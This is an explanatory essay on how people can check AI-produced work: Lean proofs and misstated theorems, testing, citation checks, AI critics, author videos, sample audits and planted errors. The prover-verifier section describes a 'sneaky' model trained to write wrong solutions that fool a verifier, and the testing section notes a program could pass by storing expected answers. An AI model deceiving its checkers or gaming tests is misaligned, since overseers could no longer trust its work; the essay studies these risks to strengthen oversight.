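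Such proofs used to take years to write. Hales (2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page OpenAI paper, a task that took OpenAI 17 hours. The estimate is very rough, because it uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long. Even if it is ten times too high, people whose work is correct can now supply a formal proof in far less time than before.

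In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. It is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers verified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

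A person still had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines that someone has to read. In the main definition, if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Mathematicians leave zeta undefined at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. An early version of the formal statement did not exclude 1. If Lean's arbitrary value there had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

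When someone misstates a theorem in Lean, a statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because nobody can prove a false statement. For example, if someone accidentally limited Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat himself could prove, Lean would accept a proof of that case as readily as a proof of the whole theorem.

Similarly, a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily assume that any paper with Lean code has had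 its main theorem checked.

Some statements are also much longer than twenty lines. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right, since a botched statement would probably have been false and so impossible to prove.

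The checking software can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. Lean had two ways of computing the same piece of text, and they gave different answers. The security firm used the mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, was not at fault. Anyone who had Lean list the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one, that the compiled code is correct.

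AI found several more serious bugs in 2026, including some in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the response, which was to encourage people to write more checkers (there are now 36) and to build one that comes with a proof of its own reliability. A faulty proof would have to get past every checker people run on it.

### Running the code

A proof can also cover software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Here too, the proof is only as good as the statement it proves. If the theorem were only that unpacking a compressed file always gives back the original, a program that copied the file without compressing it would also satisfy it.

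Most code has no such proof, so reviewers run tests. If a program fails on a share f of possible inputs, the chance that n random tests will expose it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a program fails on one input in ten, five tests have a 41% chance of finding a failure and 29 tests have a 95% chance. A reviewer who writes as many tests as time allows will probably still miss a fault that appears on one input in 100,000.

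A fixed set of tests also has the same weakness as the magnetic stripe on a payment card. A program could pass by storing the expected answers, without doing the task. Reviewers can prevent this by choosing fresh inputs after the program is finished, just as a payment terminal generates a new unpredictable number for each transaction. They then need a way to recognise a right answer. That is easy for a sorting program, because anyone can see whether a list is in order, but harder for a program that forecasts the weather.

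A test can settle a question that reading leaves open. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to look for objections, unanimously endorsed a report of a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. The agents' agreement was weak evidence because they were all judging whether the same argument sounded right.

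Reviewers can also rerun the analysis behind a research paper to check whether the published numbers come from the code and data supplied. Rerunning it doesn't show whether the experiment was large enough to support the conclusion. In the AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues tested, graders found that the experiments were too small to do so.

### Opening the sources

A reviewer can't run a report on history or law the way they can run code, but the report's author can give a source for each claim, ideally with the page or the exact passage. The reviewer can then check that the source exists, that it contains the passage and that the passage supports the claim. If the report is correct, its author already has this information, so supplying it takes little work.

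Inventing a reference takes little effort, so references are useful only if somebody opens them. Reviewers in the study by Oliveira and colleagues preferred answers with more references, even when the references did not exist.

Software can take over the first step, checking that the cited references exist. When the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference tried out AI reviewers, they used a commercial tool to look for invented references among the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 AI reviews (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). That is about 14 citations per review. A person with less time could open a few at random. If three of the 14 were bad, checking five would give a 77% chance of finding at least one.

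A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read and understand it. A source may also support the claim but be wrong. Opening every reference won't reveal that the author left out a study with contrary findings.

### Training models to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the model to explain itself in a way that exposes mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round had two steps.

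1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky one for incorrect solutions that did.

The next verifier also learned from the sneaky solutions that had fooled the last one, so it became harder to fool. The helpful prover then had to write solutions that this stricter verifier would accept.

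The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for right answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways at once. Its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Rewarding only correctness can therefore make work harder to check, even if it makes errors rarer.

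The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. Its early solutions were full of obvious errors, while a later one contained a single mistake in turning words into an equation. People got worse at catching the mistakes, but this was a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order and may have grown tired.

The helpful prover also lost accuracy in becoming clearer. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on right answers, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, while keeping the answer the same. In their test, with smaller models, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while the original method got only 22.3%. They did not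 test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Both methods need training problems with known answers. They will help with essays or research plans only if a model that learns to write checkable explanations in mathematics also writes them in those areas, which neither experiment tested.

Better models are not necessarily easier to check. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of the working of 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12 ranked second to last on this measure. The overall pattern was weaker than that one result suggests, since two of the four most accurate models ranked first and third.

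### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work and points out errors. The reviewer can then judge a few specific claims instead of searching the whole work, which is usually easier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same programmers then rated critiques of that code. They already knew the bugs, so a confident critique that missed them was less likely to impress them.

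CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. In about three-quarters of those answers, the second rater did not agree that there was a serious problem.

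The critic's main weakness was inventing problems. When it listed more problems, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, because they often deleted its comments.

Newer AI critics still invent problems. *PRISM* (2026) pooled the critical flaws that reviewers had found in scientific papers. The most thorough AI system had found 64% of them, while individual human reviews contained 31%. At least 3.6% of that system's criticisms were invented, as were at least 16.2% of another system's.

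In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nine systems reviewed 15 machine-learning papers without planted errors, and a panel judged their criticisms. For six of the systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. But 67% of the leading models' criticisms of the mathematics were false, compared with 30% for astrophysics papers. An author has to work through the algebra to tell whether such a criticism is right, so a formal proof would help most here.

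These rates are shares of the criticisms, not of the good papers, and they can mislead. A more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false criticisms of the machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut all criticisms from 131 to 69. The false share therefore rose from 9% to 13%, even though authors would have had fewer false criticisms to answer.

False alarms become a bigger problem when a critic checks everything and real failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluators that monitor an educational product with millions of messages a month. At first only 0.6% of their flags were right, so analysts had to read about 165 false ones for each real failure. After the team revised the evaluators, 49% of flags were right, and the evaluators still caught every failure in a test set. But those failures were all unmistakable, so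 the revised evaluators could be missing more of the subtle ones than before.

### Asking the author to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks for evidence from the author as well as the paper. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

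For STOC 2027, authors must put their names on their submissions, make them public and submit no more than five each. Every paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the main ideas on camera. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. The video cannot correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

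Someone who understands a proof can record such a talk in an afternoon, but anyone else would have to learn the material or memorise a script. The video is therefore some evidence that the author understands the proof. It is also good evidence of whether the author can present the work at a conference, which is what the organisers mainly wanted to know.

A clear recorded explanation from an author is weak evidence that a proof is right. Mathematicians have sincerely and clearly explained many proofs that turned out to contain mistakes. An author could also read out an AI-written explanation, because nobody can interrupt a recording with questions. Questions in a live interview would be harder to prepare for. Requiring a recording can also cause false alarms, since an author may explain a correct paper badly.

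Watching the videos takes little time compared with checking the papers. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos come to about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one member watches each video. STOC's *Call for Papers* schedules decisions for 1 February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the videos changed any.

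### Auditing a random sample

If no quick check exists, an organisation can thoroughly check a small random sample. Suppose 2% of the items that reviewers have accepted are bad. Checking 149 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item, because the chance of finding none is 0.98^149, or just under 0.05.

| Share of items that are bad | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
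| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks an audit needs hardly depends on the total number of items. A company that accepts a million AI-written reports a year needs about as many checks as one that accepts 10,000, so audits can keep up with AI output in a way that reviewing every report can't.

If 149 checks find no bad items, the company can be fairly confident that less than 2% of its items are bad. If they find one, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%, so a precise estimate takes a larger sample.

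This arithmetic holds only if the auditor catches every bad item. An auditor who catches 80% of them would need 186 checks. The sample also has to be random, because auditors who choose items that look suspicious will mostly find the kind of error that reviewers already catch, and learn little about the rest.

Sample audits are a poor defence against rare disasters. If one item in 1,000 is bad, a company would need to check almost 3,000 items to have a good chance of finding one. If a bad item could bring down a payment system, the company should test every change to that system instead of a sample.

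### Planting errors

To measure how well airport screeners search, software inserts stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether he caught them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives several reasons for doing this. Real threats are so rare that a screener would otherwise get almost no feedback. The inserted pictures also make threats more common in the images, which should counter the tendency to miss rare things.

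In laboratory studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people found a larger share of the targets when targets were more common, which supports the second reason. Feedback also seems to improve motivation. But this evidence is indirect. A proper trial would compare screeners who see planted threats with similar screeners who don't, over months of ordinary work.

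The case for using planted errors as a measurement is stronger. McAleese and colleagues could compare people with AI critics because they knew where the bugs were. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI checker the same way, with 90 errors planted in 15 scientific papers.

A company could estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss by planting some known ones. Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors and the reviewers missed about 20. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be between about 36% and 81%, so the reviewers could have missed as few as 7 real errors or more than 50.

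The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the natural ones in their data, partly because a person had already caught the natural ones. They also trained small models to recognise tampered code, and were reassured when the models struggled. If reviewers can recognise planted errors by their style, they may catch all of them and still miss the real ones.

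Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the work is used. The reviewers must not see the list, but the software that releases the work could check each item against it and block any that still contains a planted error.
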